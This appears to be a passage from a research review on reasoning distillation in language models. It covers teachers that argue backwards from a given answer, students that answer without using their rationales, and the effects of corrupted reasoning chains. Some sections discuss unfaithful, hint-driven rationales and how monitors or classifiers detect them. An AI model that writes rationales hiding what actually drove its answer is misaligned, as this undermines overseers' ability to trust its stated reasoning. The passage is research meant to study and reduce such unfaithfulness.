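The filtered student's lead over the teacher depends on how many training cases it had for a disease. In the quarter of diseases with the fewest training cases (a median of 7), the student scored 13.3% and the teacher 14.8%. In the quarter with the most (a median of 59), the student scored 29.8% and the teacher 17.7%. The student had trained on thousands of correct diagnoses from this collection, so its lead may come from those diagnoses rather than from the rationales.

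Two further controls would help: a student trained on the diagnoses alone, and one trained on rationales from a teacher that hasn't seen the diagnosis. The second would show what harm comes from showing the teacher the diagnosis, beyond the harm from the phrase. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) gives a reason to use such controls. As in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the student trained on its own solutions, with targets from a teacher that saw a reference solution. Students could improve without the correct reference, and on several mathematics tests, showing the teacher a solution to a different problem worked better than showing it the right one.

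Filtering also changed the style of the student's reasoning. Singh and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" as self-corrections, "I'm not sure" as uncertainty, and "the diagnosis is" as a confident assertion.

| Average per response | Teacher | Unfiltered student | Filtered student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-corrections | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 4.09 | 4.53 | 2.12 |
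| Confident assertions | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

They suggest that the unfiltered student contradicts the label it invented, writing that the ground truth is one disease although the findings point to another. Removing the label would remove the contradiction. This could explain the gap between the two students, but not why the filtered student hedges only half as much as the teacher.

The teacher's figures in the table come from responses it wrote without seeing the diagnosis. The teacher may have hedged much less when it could see the diagnosis, as the teacher in Kim et al. did when it could see a worked solution. If so, the filtered student would have learned a confident style that the filter did not remove. Counting hedges in the training rationales would test this.

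The confidence is unjustified, since the filtered student is wrong in four out of five cases. All three models correct themselves more often in wrong responses than in right ones, but for the filtered student the difference could be due to chance.

### Giving the teacher a wrong answer

Singh and colleagues could measure the leak only after training a student. Ma and colleagues, whose soft-prompt method keeps the answer out of the teacher's prompt, also describe a test that needs only the teacher. They replace the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a random wrong one and have the teacher write a full rationale. The follow-rate is the share of rationales that end at the wrong answer. A teacher that works the problem out should mostly ignore the planted answer, so a high follow-rate indicates that the teacher is arguing backwards from the answer it was given.

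Even a teacher that ignores the planted answer will sometimes agree with it by accident. Suppose it has accuracy $a$ on questions with $C$ options. It errs with probability $1-a$, and the planted answer, chosen at random from the $C-1$ wrong options, matches its error with probability $1/(C-1)$. The chance rate is therefore

$$\frac{1-a}{C-1}$$

For the soft-prompt teacher, which gets 52.7% of four-option science questions right, this is $(1-0.527)/3 \approx 15.8\%$. The formula holds even if the teacher favours certain wrong options, because the planted answer is random.

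| Teacher | Science: follow-rate | Science: chance | Biology: follow-rate | Biology: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the prompt | 59.1% | 13.3% | 62.5% | 14.0% |
| Soft prompt, no answer | 15.9% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |

When its prompt included a wrong answer to a science question, the teacher defended that answer about 46 percentage points more often than chance. In one case, Ma and colleagues changed the answer in the prompt from C to A, and the teacher explained why A was correct and ruled out the other options.

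The 46-point excess may be an overestimate. A chance rate of 13.3% implies an accuracy of about 60%, but the same model scored only 29.3% on science without an answer or a soft prompt. With that accuracy, the chance rate rises to 23.6% and the excess falls to about 35 points. The samples are also small, at 44 science and 40 biology questions, though 26 matches out of 44 is well above either chance rate.

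The soft-prompt teacher's low follow-rate mainly confirms the chance formula, because the teacher's prompt has no place for an answer and so never includes the planted one. The low rate does not rule out that the teacher learned a rationalizing style earlier, because the biology rationales used to train this soft prompt came from a larger model, Qwen3-235B, which was given the correct answer.

A high follow-rate shows that a teacher will generate a rationale for whatever answer it is given. Ma and colleagues argue that a student inherits this way of reasoning, but the test does not measure whether this happens. A developer could use the test to compare prompts or teachers before paying for any training. Ma and colleagues did not try it on mathematics, where the test would first need plausible wrong numbers.

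### Phrases and styles

A fixed phrase is easy to remove because a rule can match its wording without any analysis of the surrounding argument. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe students that begin responses with "Based on the text..." even though only their teacher was given a text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training suppressed the phrase without lowering accuracy. The researchers call this fix a heuristic, and it depends on the phrase coming at the start.

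An instruction to the teacher can also keep the phrase out. *Lingshu* (2025), which introduces a medical model of that name, describes a pipeline that showed GPT-4o the correct answer and told it to reason without relying on or mentioning that answer. GPT-4o then checked each rationale for consistency with the answer. Like the correctness filter, this check would let through a rationale that argues backwards from the answer.

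A rationalizing style may not show up in any one sentence that a filter could delete. Kim and colleagues give two solutions to a problem about placing eight rooks on squares of one colour on a nine-by-nine board. Without the worked solution, the teacher considered several counting methods before noticing that the squares of each colour split into two separate groups. When shown the worked solution, it stated the split immediately. Both versions reach 40,320, and the second doesn't mention the worked solution. But the second omits the search that led to the split, and a filter that only deletes text cannot restore it.

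Even a model that reads the whole rationale may miss the style. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the hint to see whether the hint had changed it. For two of the three kinds of hint, they excluded rationales containing "hint", "expert" or "metadata". GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt and the full rationale, was worse at spotting hint-driven answers than a small classifier that read the answering model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning.

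That comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, had only instructions. A stronger model might do better. The classifier also needs the teacher's activations, which a developer cannot get from a closed model such as GPT-4o.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, change the teacher's writing during training, which avoids the need for a list of phrases. Teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher's prompt contains extra information $i$ about the task $q$. The teacher earns a reward $R$ for success and pays a penalty for text $c$ that the student would be unlikely to write:

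$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(c) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(c \mid q, i)}{\pi(c \mid q)}\right]$$

The weight $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Mentioning a ground truth would incur a large penalty, because the model would rarely do so without seeing one. In principle, choosing the right method without explaining why would also be penalized heavily. Penaloza and colleagues found that the full method, which also trains the student on the teacher's text, beat ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on tasks such as travel planning. The full method requires a teacher that the developer can train.

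## Students that answer without using the rationale

A teacher's rationale can be sound and still have no effect on the student's answer. A student that writes its reasoning before it answers may learn to write plausible reasoning and, separately, to guess the answer directly from the question. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a student of GPT-3.5. The question describes a fuchsia dog leash and a teal necklace and asks whether the leash is turquoise. The student wrote that the leash is fuchsia, then answered yes.

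Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the problem as two routes from the prompt $P$ to the answer $A$, one through the chain of thought $C$ and one around it. A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. One condition is that, once the chain is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

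Another condition is that changing the rationale changes the answer. Ordinary training on rationales enforces neither condition, because it rewards the right answer however the student reached it. Students are most likely to answer directly when the question contains an easy cue. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) finds this in small models trained on modular arithmetic, which skipped their written steps more often on problems whose numbers allowed a shortcut.

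### Do human-written rationales help?

Before models wrote most rationales, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether human-written rationales make a model rely less on spurious cues. They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on SNLI and CommonsenseQA, with and without rationales. Their SNLI tests included HANS and a "hard" subset of 333 test pairs whose artifacts point to the wrong label, which they selected using Gardner and colleagues' significance test.

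The table shows how many points the rationales added to accuracy on the hard subset. A dash means no clear change.

| Model | 1,000 training pairs | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.8 |
| T5-base | – | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | +3.6 | +1.3 | – |
| BART-large | +2.0 | – | – |
| T5-large | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 large | +3.6 | – | – |

Rationales tended to help when training data was scarce and to have no effect or hurt when it was plentiful. The effects were small, since two points on this subset is about seven pairs. On HANS, rationales gained GPT-2 large 2 to 3 points at every training size, while both T5 models mostly lost a few. Without rationales, no model scored above 64% on HANS, where chance is 50%. Results on CommonsenseQA were mixed and mostly within the margin of error.

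These models wrote the rationale after the label, so it could not guide the answer. Any benefit had to come from training on the explanations. Their content mattered. With 1,000 pairs, matching rationales raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard subset by 2.0 points, while rationales shuffled between pairs lowered it by 2.5. But good explanations in the training data were not enough to stop a model from using artifacts.

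### Training a student to follow its rationale

In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) put the rationale before the answer and tried to make the student use it. They defined a shortcut as a correlation between question and answer that lets the student bypass the rationale. They attributed part of the problem to the teacher. Of 100 rationales they read that GPT-3 had written for yes/no questions, 42% added nothing to the question and 37% did not justify the answer, so a student would gain little from using them.

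One of their questions is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. Their teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, received the correct answer, no, and had to generate an explanation for it. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, it generated the explanation that the back is a part of the body and not a fruit, so the person would not enjoy it.

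Contrastive decoding favours tokens that are likely because of the answer. At each step, the teacher computes the probability of each token $t$ twice, given the question $q$ and the text so far $c$, once with the correct answer $a^*$ and once with a wrong or empty answer $a'$. It then picks the token with the highest score:

$$\log P(t \mid q, a^*, c) + \log \frac{P(t \mid q, a^*, c)}{P(t \mid q, a', c)}$$

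Suppose "fruit" has a probability of 30% with either answer, while "labour" has 15% with the correct answer and 3% with the wrong one. Greedy decoding picks "fruit", but the contrastive rule picks "labour" because it scores −0.3 and "fruit" scores −1.2. In an actual example, with "yes" as the wrong answer, the teacher wrote that the spine supports the body, so a person with back pain could not pick strawberries. Human raters judged that 63% of the contrastive rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of the greedy ones, though agreement between raters was only modest.

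The second part of the method is counterfactual training. The teacher receives the wrong answer as if it were correct and writes a rationale for it. For the strawberry question, it might argue that picking fruit is gentle exercise and that gentle exercise relieves back pain. The student trains on both versions:

| Example | Student receives | Student must write |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | the question | the rationale about the spine, then "no" |
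| Counterfactual | the question and the rationale about exercise | "yes" |

With $r'$ for the counterfactual rationale, the full loss is

$$-\sum_{i} \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i})$$

The first sum covers the factual rationale and its answer. The second covers only the wrong answer, so the student does not learn to write the false rationale. A student that answers from the question alone cannot fit both examples, because the same question has two answers.

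Wang and colleagues labelled every example with the keyword "Factual" or "Counterfactual" to avoid confusing the student, but this leaves a loophole. On a yes/no question, a student could answer directly and flip its answer whenever it sees "Counterfactual", without reading the rationale. This fails with more than two options, because the keyword doesn't indicate which wrong answer to give.

Wang and colleagues trained three-billion-parameter T5 students on four question-answering datasets, two with yes/no or true/false answers and two with five or eight options. They measured faithfulness by how much a rationale $r$ helps another model, the simulator, predict the student's answer $\hat a$:

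$$\text{Acc}(q, r \to \hat a) - \text{Acc}(q \to \hat a)$$

Students trained on contrastive rationales were generally more faithful than those trained on greedily decoded rationales, and counterfactual training increased faithfulness further. All the distilled students had similar accuracy. But the faithfulness score also goes up when a rationale simply states the conclusion, whether or not the student used the rationale to answer.

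In a second, more direct test, Wang and colleagues replaced half of the tokens in each student's rationale at random and fed the result back to the student. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so it had hardly used its rationales. Students of the contrastive teacher lost more than students of the greedy one, and those with counterfactual training lost the most. The same pattern held on the true/false dataset, which suggests that the students did not rely on the loophole alone.

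The greedy and contrastive rationales came from the same teacher and covered the same questions, so the difference in the students' faithfulness must come from the teacher's text. But a student can learn to answer without using its rationale even when the teacher isn't a model, since the student trained on human-written rationales did so too. That student was slightly more accurate than the others, perhaps because it exploited correlations between questions and answers. Larger students were also more accurate but less faithful. The experiments cannot show whether the faithful students relied less on these correlations, because the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, where the correlations presumably still held.

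### Learning from correct and erroneous rationales

Xie and colleagues also define the shortcut as a spurious correlation between question and answer. In their method, CoPeD, GPT-3.5 writes a correct and an erroneous rationale for each training question. The student learns to write the correct rationale and then the answer. When given the erroneous rationale, it learns to write the correct one instead of an answer. The two tasks have equal weight in the loss.

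CoPeD also gives some examples more weight. For each example it computes a loss on the rationale, $L_r$, and a loss on the answer, $L_a$, and sets

$$w \propto \exp\left(-\frac{L_r + L_a + |L_r - L_a|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. Xie and colleagues describe the difference term as a measure of how well rationale and answer fit together. However, the numerator is always equal to $2\max(L_r, L_a)$, so the weight depends only on whichever loss is larger. An example gets a high weight whenever the student finds both parts easy to predict. That includes an example with a bland, predictable rationale and an answer that the question gives away, which is exactly the kind that teaches the shortcut.

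The students' accuracy did improve. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 difficult tasks, a LLaMA2-7B student scored 69.8%, up from 58.5% with ordinary distillation. Its average over this and four other benchmarks was 52.9%, up from 44.3%. SCOTT averaged only 31.6% in the same comparison, so SCOTT may not preserve accuracy with other teachers and tasks.

To measure faithfulness, Xie and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether each rationale supported the student's answer. The share judged to support it rose from 74.2% to 81.2%. Rationales and answers therefore matched more often, but the rationales may not have produced the answers. A student that reasons well and separately guesses well will also give matching ones, so the measure can rise just because the student became more accurate.

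One of the paper's examples shows how a consistent rationale can contain a shortcut. In this puzzle, Michael lies. Leda says that Michael lies, Delbert says that Leda tells the truth, Tamika says that Delbert tells the truth, and Fidel says that Tamika lies. Leda, Delbert and Tamika are therefore truthful and Fidel is not. The CoPeD student listed Leda and Fidel as liars and Delbert and Tamika as truthful, then correctly answered that Fidel does not tell the truth. Xie and colleagues present this as better than the teacher's reasoning, but the student was wrong about Leda and derived none of its labels. The labels fit a simpler rule that calls a speaker a liar if their statement ends in "lies". If Michael told the truth, Fidel would too, but the rule would still call Fidel a liar.

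Puzzles with the first sentence reversed would have tested for this rule. CoPeD's "out-of-domain" tests are instead other general benchmarks, such as school science questions, that weren't designed to make a particular shortcut fail.

### Filtering out chains that jump to the answer

In work on hard mathematics problems, researchers often use "shortcut" instead to mean a step that a teacher could write only because it had seen the answer. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to remove such steps from the teacher's data. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, first attempts each problem 30 times without help. If at most one attempt succeeds, they take ten failed chains and search the first third of each for the step where the teacher's uncertainty about its next tokens rises most sharply. They cut the chain just before that step, give the teacher the correct answer and let it continue.

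Because chains written with the answer in view can harm a student, HEAL then filters them. After splitting a chain into steps $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, it computes for each step

$$R_t = \frac{\text{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\text{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + 0.01}$$

The numerator is the step's perplexity, which is high if the step is surprising. The denominator is the negative log-probability of the correct answer $a$ after that step, which is low if the teacher now gives that answer a high probability. A step with a perplexity of 8 scores about 270 if the answer's probability after it is 98%, while a step with a perplexity of 1.5 scores about 0.8 if that probability is 14%. HEAL ignores the last two steps, where a chain normally states its result, and discards the 20% of chains with the highest peaks.

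The formula may also catch good reasoning. A chain that derives the answer halfway and then checks it has a denominator near 0.01 at every later step, so even unsurprising checks score around 100. In an audit of the data, GPT-5.4 read 30 chains from each of several groups:

| Chains | Acceptable | Invalid reasoning | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without help | 29 | 1 | 0 |
| Repaired, before filtering | 22 | 4 | 4 |
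| Repaired, after filtering | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Discarded by the filter | 13 | 7 | 10 |

The discarded chains were clearly worse than those kept, though almost half of the discarded ones were acceptable. The improvement from 22 to 27 could be due to chance in samples this small.

A Qwen2.5-14B student trained with the full HEAL method averaged 58.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for a student trained only on the teacher's unaided correct chains with the same sampling budget. Removing the filter lowered accuracy from 54.0% to 42.1% on AIME 2024 and by 2 to 4 points on the other four benchmarks. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and removing any other main component of HEAL lowered accuracy there about as much, so the filter does not stand out as the cause of the gain. Zhang and colleagues audited the teacher's chains but not the students', so it is unclear whether the filter made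 the students less likely to jump to an answer.

### Learning away from a shortcut-prone copy

In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) keep the chains but change what the student learns from them. Teacher and student are copies of one model. The teacher's prompt includes an expert's solution, which the teacher expands into a detailed chain. The researchers distinguish two kinds of shortcut. Didactic shortcuts are steps the expert omitted because a human reader can fill them in. Rationalization shortcuts are bad arguments the teacher uses to reach a result it has already read.

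To identify rationalization shortcuts, they use a third copy of the model, the negative reference. Its prompt contains the final answer and a list of intermediate results, but none of the expert's reasoning. This copy should tend to jump from one result to the next. At each token of the chain, the student learns to match the teacher's distribution $p_T$ and to move away from the negative reference's distribution $p_N$:

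$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_T) - \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p_N)$$

Here $\pi$ is the student's distribution, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. If the student could take any distribution, the best one would be

$$\pi(t) \propto \left(\frac{p_T(t)}{p_N(t)^{\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

The correction is small. If the teacher assigns two tokens equal probability and the negative reference rates the first four times as likely as the second, the student should favor the second by only about 17%.

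Like SCOTT, this method compares a model's predictions under two prompts, but for nearly the opposite purpose. SCOTT's teacher wrote rationales that had little to do with the answer, so SCOTT favours tokens that become likely when the teacher is given the answer. Mendes and colleagues penalise tokens that are likely when a model is given the results but not the reasoning, because their teacher might rely too much on the results.

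The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 32 attempts. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the trained model solved 46% at least once in 128 attempts. It solved 44% when the loss left out the negative reference, and 41% before training. A student trained to imitate the negative reference solved only 38%. The researchers expected this order, but including the negative reference in the loss added only two solved problems. Single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 4.1% before training to 4.3% after.

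Mendes and colleagues also found that students that learned to reproduce the chains token by token did better on the training problems, but worse on the test problems, than students trained with the contrastive loss. They take this as confirmation that ordinary training teaches shortcuts. But memorising the training problems would also produce this pattern, and they did not measure how often the students' own chains contain unjustified jumps.

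For HEAL and this method, the student's prompt contains no answer to work back from, so every test problem is in one sense a case where the shortcut fails. Accuracy therefore shows whether a student can manage without the answer, but not whether it guesses from the wording of the question, the shortcut that SCOTT and CoPeD are meant to prevent.

### Faithful is not the same as robust

Faithfulness concerns the link between a rationale and an answer, so a faithful rationale doesn't make a student robust to misleading shortcuts. For example, a student that uses the word-overlap heuristic could write "every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so it is entailed". This rationale is completely faithful, but the student would still fail HANS.

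Jia and colleagues gave two models graduate-level science questions with a hint and kept only the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of its cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54%, so Qwen3-8B was much more faithful.

Training for faithfulness can also leave the shortcut in place. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one option. They rewarded chains of thought from which a second model could predict how the first would answer without the cue. The first model can do well by admitting that the professor's opinion decided its answer. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the training raised a score for detecting the cue's influence by 35 points. But Hase and Potts point out that the trained model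 may defer to the professor as much as before, because they rewarded it for admitting the influence rather than for resisting it.

Jia and colleagues intervened in the direct route from prompt to answer. In one version of their reinforcement learning, the training signal could not strengthen the connections that carry information along this route. Across their interventions, the models' written reasoning made their shortcuts more explicit, but the models became less susceptible to wrong hints only in some settings. Blocking the direct route does not help if the same shortcut can pass through the written reasoning.

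Faithfulness still helps a developer, because a reader or a filter can find a shortcut that appears in the rationale. In SCOTT, replacing a student's rationales with better ones also improved accuracy more when the student was faithful. But a faithful student will also follow a bad rationale. If a teacher's rationales rely on word overlap, a student with counterfactual training might do worse on HANS than one that ignores the rationales. None of these studies ran that comparison, which would need only two students trained on the same rationales, one with the counterfactual loss and one without.

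## What survives when the teacher's reasoning is corrupted

A student that answers without using its rationale may still have learned something from the text it trained on. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, February 2025) tested which parts of that text matter by damaging a teacher's long chains of thought and training students on the results. False arithmetic reduced the students' accuracy only slightly, but missing or misplaced steps could leave them less accurate than before training. This is an early result, and most of the damage was random, whereas shortcuts are systematic. Other experiments suggest that systematic errors harm students much more.

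### Damaging the chains

The teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open thinking model, and the student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which normally writes short solutions. Li and colleagues collected 4,618 of the teacher's maths solutions with correct answers, damaged them in various ways and trained a separate copy of the student on each version. They averaged each copy's accuracy over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (another US school competition) and OlympiadBench. The student scored 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on the undamaged solutions.

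In some versions, Li and colleagues damaged only the content of the steps, by replacing digits with random ones or removing sentences containing words such as "wait". For another of these versions, they used a similar number of the teacher's solutions that had ended in a wrong answer. To damage the structure, they had a language model split each chain at every backtrack, self-check or change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted some, or replaced some with steps from other problems, but left the final written solution after the chain intact.

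| Damage | Average accuracy by share damaged |
|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 100%: 63.1% |
| Random digits | 20%: 64.5%; 50%: 64.2%; 70%: 62.0%; 100%: 2.7% |
| Keyword sentences removed | 20%: 62.3%; 50%: 65.9%; 100%: 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 33%: 62.3%; 67%: 57.2%; 100%: 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 33%: 62.3%; 67%: 53.5%; 100%: 49.5% |
| Steps from other problems inserted | 33%: 63.7%; 67%: 52.0%; 100%: 44.5% |

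Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The table supports a weaker claim. Altering 70% of the digits lowered the student's score by 4.3 points. Training on undamaged chains had raised it by only 9.6, so the student lost almost half of the benefit. Structural damage to a third of the steps lowered the score by 2.6 to 4.0 points, about as much as most of the content damage did. The effects of the two kinds of damage differ clearly only when most of the steps are affected.

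Small differences in the table mean little. Removing 20% of the keyword sentences appears to do more harm than removing all of them, but the difference is probably noise, since a single AIME problem moves the average by 0.8 points. The large losses are more certain. On MATH-500 alone, the student scored 89.2% when trained on undamaged chains, 85.6% with 70% of the digits altered, and 77.0% with every step taken from another problem.

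Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, also found that students tolerate light structural damage. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems with written solutions, and scrambled the beginning of each solution. Scrambling 21% of the text did not reduce accuracy, but scrambling 29% lowered accuracy on problems with 15 operations from 98.8% to 74.9%. Students trained on solutions copied from unrelated problems got 82% of problems right, compared with 88% for students trained on answers alone. Valmeekam (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had found that models trained on unrelated reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning, so the effect probably depends on the task.

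The students in Li and colleagues' experiment also picked up habits from the damaged structure. Students trained on fully or partly shuffled chains began over 92% of their responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Those trained on chains with inserted steps sometimes announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". There is no reason for an intact chain to begin this way, so the students almost certainly learned it from the damaged data.

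Students trained on random digits learned the form of the reasoning and largely ignored its content, because a student that had learned to write random digits could not have scored 62%. But a false step doesn't always change the final answer, and when it doesn't, accuracy can't show whether the student learned it. Well-formed data can therefore teach bad steps without anyone noticing. For example, *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) reports that students gave better answers to medical questions after distillation but wrote worse reasoning. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), training on incorrect reasoning paired with correct answers produced the most accurate student on one of three question-answering datasets.

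Correct content doesn't guarantee a good student either. After Li and colleagues trained another student on short solutions from a public collection, its average score was about 44%, well below its score before training. These solutions were shorter and also had different authors, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

### Random damage and systematic errors

A simple calculation suggests why accuracy collapses only when every digit is random. Suppose each digit has a probability $c$ of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9. The training text then contains the correct digit with probability

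$$1 - c + \frac{c}{10} = 1 - 0.9c$$

and any particular wrong digit with probability $c/10$. At $c = 0.7$, these are 37% and 7%. The correct digit is still five times as likely as any other, so a student that picks the likeliest digit can get the arithmetic right. At $c = 1$, all ten digits are equally likely and the text carries no information about the correct one. The calculation ignores the corrupted digits earlier in the chain, and the arithmetic that the student already knew.

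Systematic errors don't cancel out like this. If the teacher wrote 8 instead of 7 more than half the time, 8 would become the most likely digit, and more data would only make the student more confident in it. A shortcut has the same effect because it pushes the teacher toward the same wrong conclusion whenever its cue is present.

Wrong final answers are closer to the errors that teachers really make, but these may be fairly random too. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B solve 3,000 maths problems 16 times each. They trained some students on the 22,222 correct solutions and others on the 25,778 incorrect ones. Across several student models, those trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the training problems themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base, for example, went from about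 13% to 34.6% after training only on wrong solutions to those problems, compared with 36.4% after training on correct ones. The wrong solutions to each problem probably contained different slips within otherwise useful reasoning, because if most had reached the same answer, the student would probably have learned it.

Errors do more damage when later steps build on them. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) fine-tuned a small model to add numbers by writing out each step. It learned addition perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every example were wrong, as long as the researchers corrupted them after computing all the steps. When they introduced errors during the computation, so that later steps used the wrong values, the model failed completely at error rates above 50%. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can compensate for an isolated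 error by relying on other steps, but can't do so when those steps follow from the error. A rationale built on a shortcut has the same problem, because its conclusion follows from a bad premise.

*Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (2022) compared irregular and systematic errors directly, but in prompts, without training. Errors in a minority of the worked steps lowered accuracy slightly, while errors in all of them brought it close to zero. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) provides a looser analogy from reinforcement learning, in which a faulty grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". Training collapsed when the grader always made this mistake, but was only delayed when it did so 80% of the time.

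Puduppully and colleagues offer better evidence about training, because their models had no pretraining in which to pick up the habit. They trained one model on solutions that compute only the quantities the question needs, and another on solutions that compute every quantity in the problem. On problems with 15 operations, 99.9% of the first model's solutions had no unnecessary steps, compared with 40.2% of the second's. Since 37.8% of these problems contain nothing unnecessary to compute, the second model added unnecessary steps to about 96% of the solutions where it could. Both models trained on the same problems, so the habit must have come from the written solutions.

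However, when 90% of the training solutions were padded, the model padded only about 42% of the solutions it could. The decoding method, which always chose the most likely next token, may be partly responsible. The padded solutions list their quantities in random order, which spreads the probability over many possible next steps.

Models can learn systematic mistakes as well as harmless habits like padding. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models on errors that follow from consistent misconceptions in mathematics, and the models became better at predicting the wrong answers a given misconception would produce. Their task was to simulate these mistakes, though, so the result doesn't show that a student would adopt them unprompted. A consistent flaw can do considerable harm. In the one-bit experiment from *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning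 Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), chains that stated the known answer early caused most of the 16-point loss on MATH-500.

Li and colleagues' results therefore do not rule out that students inherit a teacher's shortcuts. None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would insert the same bad argument, such as inferring entailment from word overlap, into many reasoning chains and then use a challenge set to check whether the student adopts it.

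### A student that stops backtracking

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, October 2026) measured a habit that came from ordinary distillation, without deliberate damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients. The teacher, a much stronger open model called Kimi K3, was given the ingredients and recorded product of 40,000 reactions and wrote a short explanation of each under fixed headings. The student learned to write both the explanation and the product from the ingredients alone, and its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%.

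The researchers counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively" in the reasoning, as a sign of backtracking.

| Source of the reasoning | Traces with backtracking | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's explanations | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student trained on them | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Same student after two rounds of self-training | 14.6% | 0.33 |

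The student lost its habit of backtracking, and its rate ended up very close to that of the training data. Shorter answers explain part of the change in the first column of figures, because Qwen3-8B wrote about 3,900 tokens per problem before training and about 490 after. But the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by a factor of more than 40. Training on other text might also have reduced backtracking, and the study has no control student to test this. Still, it would be surprising if the student matched the explanations this closely by coincidence.

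It is less clear where the habit in the explanations comes from. Aneesh and colleagues give two possible causes but did not separate them. Kimi K3 could see the product, so it had little reason to reconsider, and the prompt asked for a concise explanation in a fixed format. They also trained the student only on Kimi K3's explanations, not its internal reasoning, which may have contained more backtracking. So the student learned the style of the training text, which may differ from how the teacher reasons when it has to find the product itself.

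The phrase count is a rough measure that the researchers have not checked against human judgements, and they trained each model only once. Fewer such phrases need not mean worse reasoning. The same explanations raised the score of a stronger student, Qwen3.8-27B, from 26.3% to 79.0%, well above Kimi K3's own 57.4%. Before training, fewer than half of this student's responses reached an answer within the token limit, so a shorter style probably helped.

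Asking the smaller student to consider alternatives more than doubled its rate of backtracking phrases but did not improve its accuracy. When Aneesh and colleagues told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it abandoned 31% of its correct answers and fixed only 6% of its wrong ones. They suspect that it never learned when to revise because the explanations it was trained on rarely show a revision. They could not compare how often it abandoned correct answers before and after training, because before training it had almost none.

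One of the published explanations also contains a well-formed but false step. Kimi K3 wrote that a nitrogen atom in a molecule's ring attacks the other reactant, but the attacking nitrogen is in a side group. The product is correct, so a correctness filter would have kept the explanation.

### Tracing sentences to their source

The chemistry student matches its training data closely, but other students keep more of their earlier behaviour. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, December 2025) introduces a way to estimate how much they keep and applies it to three distilled models on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond.

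The distilled model first writes a full response to a test problem. The researchers split the response into sentences and feed it back to three models: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student. Each model assigns a probability to every token, given the text before it. For a sentence with $n$ tokens, they take the geometric mean, so that long sentences don't score lower just for being long:

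$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_k\right)$$

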